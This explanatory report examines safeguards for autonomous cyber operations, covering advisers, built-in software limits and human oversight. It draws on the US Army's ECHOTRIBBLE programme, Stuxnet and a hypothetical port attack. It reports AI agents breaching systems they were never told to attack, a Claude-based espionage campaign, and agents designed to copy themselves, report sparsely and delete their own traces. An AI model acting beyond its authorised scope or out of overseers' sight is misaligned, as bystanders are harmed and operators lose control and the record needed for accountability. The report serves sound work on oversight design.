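# Safeguards for autonomous cyber operations: expert advisers, built-in limits and human oversight

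## What autonomous cyber operations are and what can go wrong

An autonomous cyber operation is an action in or through computer networks that software carries out towards a set goal without a person directing each step. The goal may be to find intruders on an army's own network and shut them out, to copy files from a foreign ministry, or to disable an enemy's supply computer. People still authorise the operation and normally set its scope, meaning the systems, actions and period that the authorisation covers. They leave many smaller decisions to the software, such as which machine to examine next and when to give up on it.

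Two kinds of software can do this work. A fixed program follows rules its programmers wrote in advance, so an engineer can, at least in principle, list and check all its possible actions. An AI agent uses a learned model to choose its own steps and use tools to reach a goal. In most current agents, this is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on vast amounts of text to produce text and code. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes agentic AI as an architecture that joins such a model to planning loops and tools.

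A reviewer can read the target check in a fixed program line by line and work out when it will fail, but an agent chooses its actions as it runs, so the reviewer can only test a sample of its behaviour and impose limits from outside the model. Vignard wrote in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that no method then existed to verify that a system built on neural networks, the kind of learned model that LLMs also use, would perform as its operators asked.

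Operations also differ in whose machines they act on. A defensive operation stays on the defender's own network. Project Griffin, for example, is a US Army pilot for agents that read the Army's network sensor feeds and automatically take defensive action, DefenseScoop reports. Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology won the work in October 2026, for a combined $2.6 million according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. An offensive operation enters or disrupts somebody else's systems. In a hack-back, the defender responds to an intrusion by attacking the machine it seems to come from. Intruders often route their traffic through uninvolved people's computers, so an automatic response may hit a bystander. Edward Snowden, who leaked US National Security Agency documents, alleged that the agency's MonsterMind programme might gain an automatic counterstrike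 of this kind, and warned that an error in it could start a war by accident.

A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither. These labels fit single decisions better than whole systems, because an officer may approve the launch of an operation and then leave the software to pick its route with nobody watching. Speed can also move people out of the loop when nobody chose to remove them. Vignard noted that automated responses to network threats already ran too fast in 2017 for people to observe or control them in real time.

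In an armed conflict, the law adds three duties. Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take the feasible steps, such as verifying the target, to avoid or reduce that harm. UN groups of government experts have confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace, but states have not agreed on how it applies.

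### From a contest to an army programme

In 2016 the Cyber Grand Challenge showed that software could attack and defend without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, invited teams to build "cyber reasoning systems", which competed against each other in a final in Las Vegas. Each system had to find flaws in software, repair its own copy and exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies. DARPA wanted flaws repaired within seconds instead of the months people usually needed.

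The contest also showed how narrow such software was. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, explains that the systems relied on techniques such as fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs until it fails) and symbolic execution (working out mathematically which inputs lead to which part of the program). They handled only the file formats and classes of flaw set in advance by the competition, and their methods did not carry over to the mixed software and changing conditions of real networks. They were fixed programs under the definitions above, though they fit that category imperfectly because their designers could list the kinds of action but not the particular exploits the systems would produce.

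In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign that it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had built agents on Claude that broke into several organisations' networks at the same time. Dotterrer and colleagues write that the agents used ordinary open-source tools for probing networks and succeeded despite failings in the model's reasoning and methods.

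Dotterrer and colleagues call this the first documented autonomous cyber attack, but it was not fully autonomous. Anthropic estimated that AI did about 80 to 90 per cent of the work. By the company's account, the attackers still chose the targets and approved the main steps from one stage to the next, and they left nearly everything else to the AI. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a share of the work is a poor measure of control, because choosing a target takes little effort but determines most of what follows.

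The US Army now wants its own agents for such work. Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) is developing them under the codename ECHOTRIBBLE, with its technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia. What outsiders know comes from contractor documents, described for The Intercept in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), and from public records, reviewed in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies submitted 65 white papers, five of them presented their ideas in early October 2026, and on 8 October the assessors picked one, which CFIC does not name. The Army's slides plan a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. That schedule implies a start in late May, but the contract was still to come in October, so the plan may well slip.

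Under the publicly outlined requirements, the tool should move through infrastructure on its own, identify targets and neutralise them. According to CFIC's event page, it "must operate with minimal human oversight". It should work in both cloud systems and air-gapped ones (machines cut off from outside networks). Biddle reports that the Army, in written answers to vendors, described the programme as primarily offensive and explained that neutralising could mean disabling a threat, completely or temporarily, or deleting it from the target. One slide shows the software landing on a laptop, finding other devices on the same network and making copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC.

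According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, operators could give the agents initial triggers that set what and where to attack. The agents would report back as little as possible and delete themselves when finished.

Two of these features look like safeguards, because predefined triggers restrict the choice of target and self-deletion removes the software from a foreign machine. But the Army wants self-deletion for stealth, and it may also erase the record that an investigator would need after a mistake. The sparse reporting is harder to reconcile with any kind of oversight, because it gives a supervisor very little to monitor.

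The critics Biddle interviewed object on different grounds. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, calls it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats when AI systems have already knowingly attacked unintended targets. His opposition goes well beyond this programme, as he also founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development.

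Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security firm Abundant, warns that an agent may hit its target but take down an American water utility on the way, because the adversary has staged its operation there. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation doubts the agents' judgment. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes him comparing them with 19-year-old Marines, whom the country trusts with live ammunition because they know enough about the world to recognise an order or impulse they should not follow. Anderson's concern seems the hardest for the Army to address with the features it has requested, because a trigger can name the correct target without limiting what the agent does to the machines it passes through to get there.

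The Army has not answered these objections, and ARCYBER did not respond to Biddle's questions, including one about preventing unintended damage. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that ARCYBER's commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, told a conference a week before Biddle's article appeared that "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop". He was speaking of the agents the command currently uses, so his remark does not show how much supervision ECHOTRIBBLE would have. It is also not publicly known whether a working tool exists, or which limits the contract will require beyond the triggers.

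### The failures to prevent

An operation leaves its scope when the software reaches the right target but touches systems or takes actions that nobody authorised, as in Anderson's water utility example. This has already happened with AI agents. According to Help Net Security, in 2026 agents with no instruction to attack anything breached the AI company Hugging Face and Australian government computers.

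Software can also hit the wrong target within a valid scope if it mistakes one machine for another. A fixed program makes this mistake when its rule or target list is wrong. An agent can make it through poor inference as well. Dotterrer and colleagues report that defensive agents trained by trial and error in simulated networks make quick decisions under time pressure, such as which machine to isolate, but struggle when the network differs from those they trained on. Such an agent may cut off a healthy computer on its own side.

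Uncontrolled spread begins when software copies itself to more machines than its operators intended, as the Stuxnet worm did after its release against Iran's nuclear programme. Copying takes moments and very few resources. ECHOTRIBBLE is designed to copy itself, so its safety depends partly on what limits the number and reach of its copies.

Software can also run too long. A ceasefire may end the need for the operation, or the owner may switch a military server to civilian use while the agent is still working on it. Vignard, writing mainly about physical weapons that stay deployed for long periods, adds that the longer a system stays out of contact, the longer an adversary has to find and use a weakness in it. The Heartbleed flaw went undiscovered in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years.

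An opponent can capture an autonomous cyber system without seizing all of it. Feeding the software false data may be enough, or altering an input so slightly that a person sees no change but the model misclassifies it. Vignard describes the worst outcome as a weapon turned against civilians or against the forces that deployed it. Theft is a simpler form of capture. In 2017 a hacking group leaked EternalBlue, an attack tool that a government agency had developed, and it soon reappeared in the WannaCry ransomware.

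Escalation between states can occur even if every program works as designed. Vignard gives the example of two booksellers on a large online marketplace who both let an algorithm set their prices. Each algorithm reacted to the other, and a biology textbook that normally cost less than $40 reached a price of over $23 million before anyone noticed. Two military systems that respond automatically to each other's moves might produce what Vignard calls a "flash conflict", and a third party might set one off on purpose. The analogy shows how such a loop can arise, but it doesn't show how likely one is between armed forces. The booksellers also had time to discover their mistake before it did much harm.

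People may also not recognise an AI agent's failure when they see it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human", and the move proved to be good. Operators who have grown used to such surprises lose one of their signs that something has gone wrong, because an agent's odd step may be clever, faulty or the work of an intruder.

### Three kinds of safeguard and where they came from

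The proposed safeguards against these failures are expert advice, built-in limits and human supervision. Scientists, lawyers and ethicists can advise on whether to build and use a system, and on what terms. Built-in limits restrict the software automatically, for example through a target check, an expiry date or a cap on the number of copies. Human supervisors approve actions, watch the operation and can send a stop command, which is an outside signal that halts or removes the running software.

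Much of this thinking started with physical weapons. In November 2012 the US defence department issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which expressly excluded cyber systems. People familiar with its drafting told UNIDIR that dealing with the special problems of cyberspace would have delayed a policy the department urgently needed for robots. So the exclusion was not based on a finding that software weapons needed less control.

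Meanwhile, researchers were arguing that the two subjects belonged together. At a 2013 NATO conference on cyber conflict, Alessandro Guarino pointed out that software agents and robots differ mainly in their surroundings, since software governs the behaviour of both. At the 2014 conference, Caitríona Heinl discussed the policy questions that intelligent agents raise in active cyber defence.

By 2017, Vignard had raised all three kinds of safeguard, though more as questions and warnings than as a scheme. Vignard wrote that governments would probably need more expertise in computer science and AI. Vignard also asked whether operators could repair a deployed weapon remotely, recall it or at least trigger a fail-safe shutdown, and warned that if people can no longer step in or understand what they see, designers have removed them as a back-up safety feature. The last two points were about physical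 weapons, so applying them to cyber operations is an extension, though a natural one.

Vignard also found that governments had split the subject between two sets of talks. The talks on lethal autonomous weapons admitted outside experts and discussed human control and legal review, in which a state checks whether a weapon is lawful before using it. The expert groups on cyber security had 15 to 25 member states, met in private without observers, and did not discuss human control or legal review. Later, in 2021, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn published a volume on autonomous cyber capabilities under international law.

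Dotterrer and colleagues describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and the means to use them responsibly. They attribute it to technical weaknesses, lack of trust between operators and agents, weak governance and the risk of escalation. They argue that these problems make each other worse, so working on only one will achieve little. Their evidence is the informed judgment of a small military research team after three months of weekly discussions, with help from anonymous specialists. They did not measure how much harm any safeguard prevents.

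### The port case

In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring states are at war. One supplies its army through a commercial port, where a single logistics server holds the loading schedule for fuel and spare parts. The other's cyber command orders a military AI agent to disable that server.

The server shares a network with the port's civilian systems, which handle container bookings, customs papers, crane controls and ship berthing. Food and medicine for a city of 400,000 people pass through the port.

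The authorisation covers one server for six hours, starting at one in the morning. The agent may read information on other machines while it looks for the server, but not change anything on them. The command's network map is three weeks old. It shows a second machine with almost the same name, which runs the civilian container bookings.

One operator is on watch during the operation, and the commander and a legal adviser are on call. The agent can exchange short messages with the operator, but the connection sometimes drops for up to twenty minutes.

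## Choosing scientists, lawyers and ethicists and giving them a say

The commander in the port case has a lawyer on call and an operator on watch, but nobody whose job is to predict what the agent will do to the port's network. Treaty law expressly requires states to provide legal advisers, but no other kind of adviser. Whether a cyber command also needs scientists and ethicists, and whether any of them should be able to stop an operation, depends on what problems each would notice that the others would miss.

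### What each adviser contributes

Scientists and engineers predict how the software will behave on a particular network, how it may fail, and what else will stop working if it succeeds. Much of this depends more on the network and its administrators than on the software. Another program may depend on the database that the agent disables, and an administrator who notices an intruder may disconnect the whole site. Predictions about an AI agent are based on tests, and a commander can't judge them without knowing how closely the test network resembled the real one.

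Lawyers check whether the commander has the authority to order the operation and whether the operation complies with the law of war. *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* (Bobenrieth and Watts, 2024) explains that every US command activity needs an express source of authority, and that military lawyers spend enormous amounts of time analysing those sources. It also finds that US guidance on compliance is thinnest for cyber operations that fall short of an "attack", which in the law of war means an act of violence against the adversary. Such operations make up a significant portion of wartime cyber activity, so lawyers will often have to advise with little doctrine to guide them.

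According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law*, systems that hack back automatically would need to make complex legal and factual assessments for their use to be lawful. No lawyer can advise on each response as it happens, so the advice has to be given beforehand, as conditions on when the software may respond at all.

Ethicists raise harms that the law permits. The legal test of proportionality covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to property. It usually doesn't cover two weeks of lost wages, or a long wait for food that nobody dies from, but a commander may still decide against an attack because of such harms. An ethicist can also ask whether a state should build a lawful tool at all.

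The ethicist's role is the least established. Thompson, in *Ethical Implications of Cyber Warfare in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, a paper for a 2025 US military ethics symposium, urges leaders at all levels to consult the just war tradition before cyber missions. He wants them to put ethics first when choosing a course of action, then effectiveness, then efficiency. But he assigns nobody to advise them on this, and he writes that commanders must obtain a legal review so that their operations will have no ethical implications. On that view, the lawyer's approval also settles the ethical question, and the harms an ethicist would look for are overlooked.

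Each adviser should answer a set question in writing before the work moves on. This puts the adviser's position on record, so investigators can later compare it with what happened. The record matters even more if the software erases itself, as the US Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do.

| Adviser | When the advice can still change something | Question to answer in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist or engineer | When officials write the requirements, after testing, and while planners prepare each operation; on call while the software runs | What will the software probably do on this network, what else could it disrupt, and which of these predictions rest on tests? |
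| Lawyer | During design, at the legal review before first use, and in the planning of each operation; on call in case the facts change | Who has authority for each kind of action, and which change in the facts would make the operation unlawful? |
| Ethicist | Before the state decides to build or buy, when commanders write standing rules, and before any new kind of operation | Who would suffer harm that the law allows, and why should the commander accept it? |

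### The legal duty to provide advisers

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise military commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on what instruction troops should receive in them. The duty applies in peacetime and war. Each state judges when advisers are necessary and which level is appropriate, and the article gives advisers no veto. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its commanders also have legal advisers.

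Some international lawyers argue that states must give their forces specialised technical as well as legal advice when those forces develop, program or deploy autonomous cyber capabilities. They base this on the duty to respect the Geneva Conventions and ensure respect for them, which they read as requiring states to take practical steps to prevent unintended violations throughout a system's life.

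They also rely on the duty of precaution. In a cyber operation, verifying the target usually means interpreting maps of a network, so a commander who can't interpret them needs somebody who can. This second argument seems more persuasive because it bases the need for an expert on a decision the law already requires the commander to make.

The argument has weak points, though. Precaution requires only what is practically possible in the circumstances, so a state with few specialists could claim that it had none to spare. Article 82 mentions only legal advisers, which makes it harder to read a general right to technical advice into the rest of the treaty. States have published hardly any practice on autonomous cyber capabilities that might settle the point. The argument does not support a duty to appoint ethicists, so a state that appoints them does so by choice and can reverse the decision.

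### Position and power

An embedded adviser works inside the command and sees a plan while it can still change. The planners know the adviser and are more likely to share awkward facts. But embedded advisers are less independent, because they share the unit's aims and may need the commander's good opinion for their next post. An outside adviser has less to lose by objecting, but usually learns only what the command decides to disclose.

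The British Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel mixed the two arrangements. Its terms of reference, the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020), made membership by invitation only and gave seats to four defence officials. The ministry's own AI and autonomy unit was to supply the briefings and evidence. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the ministry's chief scientific adviser chaired the December 2025 meeting. The other attendees included academics, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and Richard Moyes, a co-founder of the campaign group Article 36.

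The mixture drew questions in Parliament. Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023), from a group that campaigns against military drones and AI, reports that Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, pressed one of the academics about sitting on a "hybrid panel". The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), from the first meeting, already warn of possible conflicts of interest. Excluding industry has a drawback too, because an industry engineer may well understand best how such systems fail. The ministry's control over the evidence seems the more serious limit, because even a fully independent member can't object to a project they haven't been told about.

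Advisers could also hold a veto, since software can do irreversible damage in seconds and a commander under pressure may ignore advice that is not binding. But the law of war places the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide on an attack, and a veto would let a commander blame a lawyer for a bad decision. It would also give commanders a reason to pick compliant advisers.

A middle course looks better for operations, where the commander may reject the advice but must record the reasons and send them to the next headquarters up. The case for a veto is stronger when releasing new software, because an engineer who finds that the target check fails can block the release without causing anyone to lose a battle.

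The remaining choice is between a standing panel and a single person on call. A panel brings several disciplines to the same problem, but it works slowly. The British panel planned to meet often at first and then quarterly, but it held only eleven meetings between March 2021 and December 2025, roughly one every six months. The eleventh lasted 90 minutes. Such a panel can shape standing rules, but it can't help an officer whose agent finds an unexpected machine at two in the morning. A person on call can, but may be tired and has only one person's knowledge.

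### Lawyers in cyber commands

US Cyber Command, the headquarters for American military cyber operations, started with a small legal office. *The Brave New World of Cyberspace Operations* (Brown, 2011) describes seven legal posts and one administrator. Gary Brown, the command's first chief lawyer, organised the office so that every lawyer worked on cyber operations, international law and intelligence law, as well as routine matters such as the rules on fundraisers.

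By April 2023 the work had grown a great deal. AFCEA's *U.S Cyber Command's Evolution Is Underwritten by Legal Authorities* reports that the commander, Gen. Paul Nakasone, told the command's legal conference that he had "leaned very heavily" on his chief lawyer to explain what new policies allowed. The lawyers then worked out how far the command could cooperate with private companies. Nakasone said that the pace of operations was much faster in 2023 than in 2020, when his lawyers were already very busy.

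His account shows that demand for legal advice grew, but he gave no staff numbers, so it doesn't show whether the office kept up. He was also praising lawyers at a legal conference. Still, a commander who asks what he may do before acting is at least consulting his advisers. His examples concern the extent of the command's powers, and none involves a lawyer who prevented harm to civilians.

Legal advice can become much scarcer in a large war. Bobenrieth and Watts recount a November 2017 exercise simulating large-scale combat against an opponent of nearly equal strength. The unit's senior lawyers were busy with operations elsewhere, so a lawyer less than a year out of law school became the only legal adviser in the operations centre of a corps, a formation that normally commands several divisions. For three weeks she monitored and advised on everything the centre did, including its cyber operations.

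Bobenrieth and Watts call this extraordinary by current standards but expect it to become more normal. An enemy can detect a large headquarters by its electronic signals and strike it, so the US Army plans smaller and more scattered command posts. The Army also wants to use cyber operations in nearly every battlefield activity, and authority over some of them may move down to those posts. Generalist lawyers would then do much of the work that specialists do now. Bobenrieth and Watts want clearer written doctrine to support them. This would help with recurring questions, but lawyers couldn't use it to predict what a particular agent will do.

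The lone lawyer would arguably have satisfied Article 82, which requires only that a legal adviser be available to the commander. A weakness of the rule is that it sets no standard for the adviser's workload or expertise. Bobenrieth and Watts don't report how often the commander followed her advice or whether she made mistakes, so the exercise is evidence that an adviser was strained, but not that civilians were harmed. Organisers of a cyber range could get better evidence by giving several teams the same mission, letting only half of them consult advisers, and counting the civilian machines that each team disrupted.

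Lawyers' limited technical knowledge is well documented, including by military lawyers themselves. Davis and Biller (2022), in *Air Force Cyber Law Primer*, warn that operators know the technical vocabulary but can't always recognise its legal relevance, so lawyers must learn how the technology works. Their primer therefore starts with routers, addresses and malware. Volunteers spent hundreds of hours writing it, many of them off duty. Kurt Sanger, a former Cyber Command lawyer, told The Record that most cyber operations did not fit the standard procedures and terms he had learned in the military.

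Lawyers' training in cyber operations has been improving. *Military Lawyers Help Cyber Warriors Navigate the 21st Century Battlefield*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the Cyber Shield exercise included lawyers for the first time in 2016. But no course will teach a lawyer to forecast how an AI agent will behave. It is more realistic to have a lawyer and an engineer read the plan together, so that the lawyer can ask, for example, whether the target shares storage with a hospital, and the engineer can find out.

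### Advice that comes too late

Some critics complain that lawyers get involved too early. The Washington Times (2012) quoted one who accused the US government of "over-lawyering" its defence against cyber attacks. He wanted the military to decide first how to defend its networks and then let lawyers "approve or tweak" the plan. He has a point, because arguments about authority can delay an urgent defence.

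But for autonomous software, his order of work would create the opposite problem. By the time planners choose a target, engineers have decided whether the software copies itself, what it records and how often it reports. The Army's requirements for ECHOTRIBBLE already include minimal human oversight. A lawyer who first sees such a tool when an operation is due can forbid or restrict its use but can't redesign it.

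Even early advice is of little use if nobody has time to check the facts behind it. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* draws on a Bloomberg investigation of a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 157 people on 28 February 2026. The site was once part of the military compound next door, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in a few days, whereas similar work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

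Citing Military Times, Drone Wars UK adds that Maven, the AI targeting system US forces used, drafts a legal justification for each strike. These drafts may leave lawyers more time for hard cases, but may also reduce the lawyers' job to signing a text written to support a decision already made. More than six months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not published its findings, so outsiders couldn't tell what part legal advice played. Minab was a physical strike, but planners of cyber operations also work from target lists that go out of date.

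### From ethical principles to engineering requirements

Ethical advice can fail because engineers don't know how to build what it recommends. A contractor can't test for a principle such as "responsible use". Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, tried to solve this problem for the US Navy at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research centre the Navy funds. Their team read almost 200 documents, including some from groups that want to ban autonomous weapons, and extracted 4,641 concerns. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, they sorted the remaining 565 into 13 categories.

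They wrote each concern as a question, which a procurement official can turn into a contract requirement for what the system "shall" do and a commander can use as a checklist item before a mission. One category covers operational records, which should preserve the system's inputs, actions and results for later analysis. That requirement would conflict openly with the plans for ECHOTRIBBLE, so the Army would have to drop the requirement or change the tool, and somebody would have to put that choice in writing. Another category covers whether a mission might last so long or spread so far that the original risk assessment no longer holds, a natural concern with software that copies itself.

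The method leaves a gap where an ethicist would be most useful. The team deleted concerns they considered impossible to measure, test or otherwise act on. This made the list practical, but such a filter tends to remove the objection that some decisions should never pass to a machine, however well it performs. They also use "ethical" to cover domestic and international law, regulation and ethical considerations, so a project could satisfy many of the requirements without discussing any harm that the law doesn't already forbid.

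The checklist does not rank its 565 items, because the importance of each depends on the operation. Nor does it treat frequent mention as a sign of importance. The ability to recognise a surrender is clearly vital in some settings, yet only two of the documents mention it. Advisers are therefore still needed to decide which items matter in a particular operation, such as one involving a port server.

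To validate the list, Stumborg and colleagues sent it to specialists in defence organisations that review, test or try out autonomous systems. Some of them objected to items that contradicted their own organisation's position. The team had no authority to settle these disputes and recommended that the defence department do so. This is modest evidence that expert advice tends to favour the position of the adviser's employer. The comments helped make the list more complete, but to learn whether projects that use it cause less harm, researchers would have to compare the failures of systems built with and without such requirements.

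### Defence ethics bodies

Some of the British panel's influence can be traced in documents. The Ministry of Defence says the panel's expertise "underpinned" the ministry's AI ethics principles. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) dates the five principles to 2022 and the more detailed policy directives to 2024. The panel plausibly influenced the text, since its main task was to comment on policy. But the ministry does not identify a principle that would have read differently without the panel. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), from the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the government unit that helped to create the panel, describes it as "advisory only".

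Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) draws on panel papers that the group obtained under freedom of information law. It criticises the ministry for continuing AI work while its ethical framework and guidelines were still in draft. This supports the charge that a panel can make work already under way look respectable, but it doesn't prove that any of the projects would have harmed people or that faster advice would have changed them.

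The decision that most clearly changed was whether to publish the panel's minutes. In 2020 the ministry planned to keep them private. Independent members repeatedly pressed for openness, and in August 2023 Drone Wars UK published the papers it had obtained. A month later, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023), the ministry wanted to start publishing minutes itself. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record a further call for openness after a House of Lords inquiry, and by the tenth meeting, in February 2025, publication had become routine.

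Members, campaigners and peers all pushed for the change, so the panel can't take sole credit for it. The change matters because published minutes let outsiders see which questions the ministry put to its advisers. None of these records shows the panel stopping or altering a weapon or an operation.

Drone Wars UK reported in 2026 that the ministry had replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", around the time ministers exempted a new £100 million task force for rapid AI development from standard financial and procedural controls. Drone Wars UK is a critic of the ministry, and its account does not describe the new group's powers. If the account is right, it shows how easily a government can dissolve an ethics body that has no basis in law, whereas a state bound by Article 82 could not abolish its legal advisers in the same way.

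France's Defence Ethics Committee, created in 2020, has a similar advisory role. In 2021 it rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons and accepted partly autonomous ones under human command. The defence minister had already ruled out fully autonomous weapons in 2019, so on that point the committee endorsed existing policy. Australian defence scientists put more weight on procedure. Their 2021 method for ethical AI includes a checklist and a risk matrix for project teams, and a formal plan of legal and ethical assurance for more demanding projects. This method brings ethical questions to engineers earlier than a committee that meets twice a year could, but it also leaves teams to assess their own work.

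### The advisers in the port case

The engineer would probably change the port plan the most. The engineer should ask for fresh reconnaissance to replace the old map, and explain in writing how the agent will distinguish the target from the similarly named booking machine. The command also needs to know whether the cranes or the berthing system take data from the logistics server. If they do, disabling the correct machine could still halt the unloading of food. The port's staff might also halt it by shutting down the whole network once they discover the intrusion.

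With those answers, the lawyer can give an opinion on the actual operation. The logistics server is very likely a lawful target even if it also handles some civilian cargo, but the proportionality assessment must then include the expected civilian damage. The lawyer should also write down which discoveries would end the approval, such as a shared database or doubt about the server's identity. The agent can't consult anyone while the connection is down, so its instructions must include these conditions before launch.

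Suppose the engineer expects the port to lose its container bookings for two days, causing delays but no deaths or injuries. The lawyer may conclude that the law permits this. The ethicist would ask who in the city would be waiting for those containers, and whether the command could pick a night with no medical cargo due or arrange for the port to receive instructions for restoring its civilian systems. Either step might delay the operation or make it harder to keep secret. The commander may refuse for that reason, but should explain the refusal in writing.

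The command should add the engineer to the on-call list for all six hours. The legal adviser is already on call, and the ethicist's work is finished before the launch. If the agent reports two servers that both seem to match the target, the operator will need a technical answer before the legal adviser can give useful advice.

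## Limits built into the software

While the connection to the port is down, built-in limits have to enforce the conditions that the engineer and the lawyer set before launch. Each limit combines a measurement, such as a machine's name or the time of day, with a rule about what the software may do next. The limit fails if the measurement is wrong or the rule doesn't fit what the software finds on the network. With an AI agent, it can also fail if the agent acts without applying the rule.

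### Where the software may act

A target check, the main protection against hitting the wrong machine, compares a machine with a stored description of the target and runs the damaging part of the software only if they match. The description must list features that the target has and its neighbours lack, so somebody must have studied both recently. A name alone is a poor feature, since administrators often name machines in series. Even a check that works perfectly can lead to a mistake, because it identifies the machine but not its current use. For example, a server that an army handed over to a hospital last week would still match a description based on its serial number.

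A permitted network range lists the addresses that the software may contact. It could protect the American water utility in Hyrum Anderson's example if the planners know which addresses belong to the utility. That knowledge goes out of date as network providers reassign addresses. A cloud company may also run a ministry's files and a clinic's appointments at the same address. And because the range restricts only what the software contacts, damage to a machine inside it can still disrupt programs outside it that depend on that machine.

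### What it may do, and how sure it must be

A list of forbidden actions can stop software from deleting backups, changing passwords or sending commands to a crane, even on a machine it may lawfully access. Whoever writes the list has to foresee each harmful action, which is feasible for a fixed program. An agent with general-purpose tools can cause the same harm in ways that nobody thought to list. A list of permitted actions is safer for agents, because anything its writers overlooked stays blocked. However, the agent will sometimes fail at its task because a harmless action it needs is not on the list, and commanders may not like that.

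A minimum confidence level stops the software from acting on a weak guess. The level means little unless testers have checked, on networks like the one the software will enter, how often it is right when it reports that level. Even software that is usually right can be wrong about most of the machines it flags when the target is rare. Suppose the port has 200 machines, and the software classifies any one of them correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will probably recognise the logistics server, but it will also wrongly flag about ten of the other 199, so a flagged machine has only about a 9 per cent chance of being the target. For 19 flags in 20 to be right, the error rate on the other machines would have to fall to about one in 4,000.

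### How long it may run and how far it may spread

An expiry date ends an operation whose purpose or authority has lapsed, even if the operators have lost contact with the software. The software needs a reliable clock, but the clock on someone else's machine may be set wrongly. Designers also have to choose whether the date only blocks new infections, which leaves existing copies running, or ends all activity, which may still leave the damage in place.

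A cap on copies restricts uncontrolled spread. The cap can be a total, such as ten machines, but copies that can't communicate with each other can't keep a common count. Designers may therefore limit how many copies each copy can make, though that limit alone doesn't determine the total number of copies.

### What happens after a fault or at the end

A safe state is the condition the software falls back to when something goes wrong, such as a dropped link or two contradictory measurements. Usually the software stops acting and waits. This keeps a small fault from growing, but only if the software can detect the fault and stopping is safe. A program that halts halfway through rewriting a database may leave the database in a worse condition than if the program had finished.

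Self-removal deletes the software when its work is done, so that no forgotten copy keeps running and an adversary has less to study and reuse. The software needs to log everything it changes, and the log should reach the operators before the software deletes itself. The software can't remove itself from a machine that is switched off, and an administrator who restores a backup may restore the software as well.

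Reversible effects allow operators to undo a mistake. Pausing a service is easier to undo than wiping its disk, and keeping a copy of the old settings makes recovery quicker. Operators need a tested method for reversing the effect and continued access to the machine, which they lose if its owner disconnects it. Restoring the computer also does not undo harm to people during the outage, such as a patient missing a dose of medicine.

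### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, had several of these limits, and researchers have published analyses of it. It was a fixed program. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) note in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that it needed human help to get into the plant's computer system but then manipulated data without real-time instructions. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* explains that the worm had to carry the sabotage code with it because the target computers were unlikely to have an internet connection.

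Stuxnet's sabotage code acted on only one model of industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery. It did so only if the controller was connected to at least 33 frequency converter drives, which set the speed of motors, from one or both of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. The code monitored the drives for nearly 13 days before it interfered. The attackers expected the drives to run at 807 to 1,210 hertz. In one version of the attack, the code set their maximum frequency to 1,410 hertz, then to 2, then to 1,064, while hiding its changes from the plant's staff.

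An earlier version of Stuxnet relied on even more specific knowledge. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that this version compared the labels in the plant's control program with a naming scheme that matched Natanz, down to the number of centrifuges in each linked group. It repeated the check whenever an engineer loaded a new program onto the controller. Repeating the check is a good model for other operations, because a target may change between reconnaissance and attack.

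Such a check requires a lot of resources. Symantec speculates that the attackers needed the plant's design documents, a replica with the same equipment, and five to ten core developers for about six months. The check seems to have worked, since no other plant is publicly known to have suffered the same sabotage.

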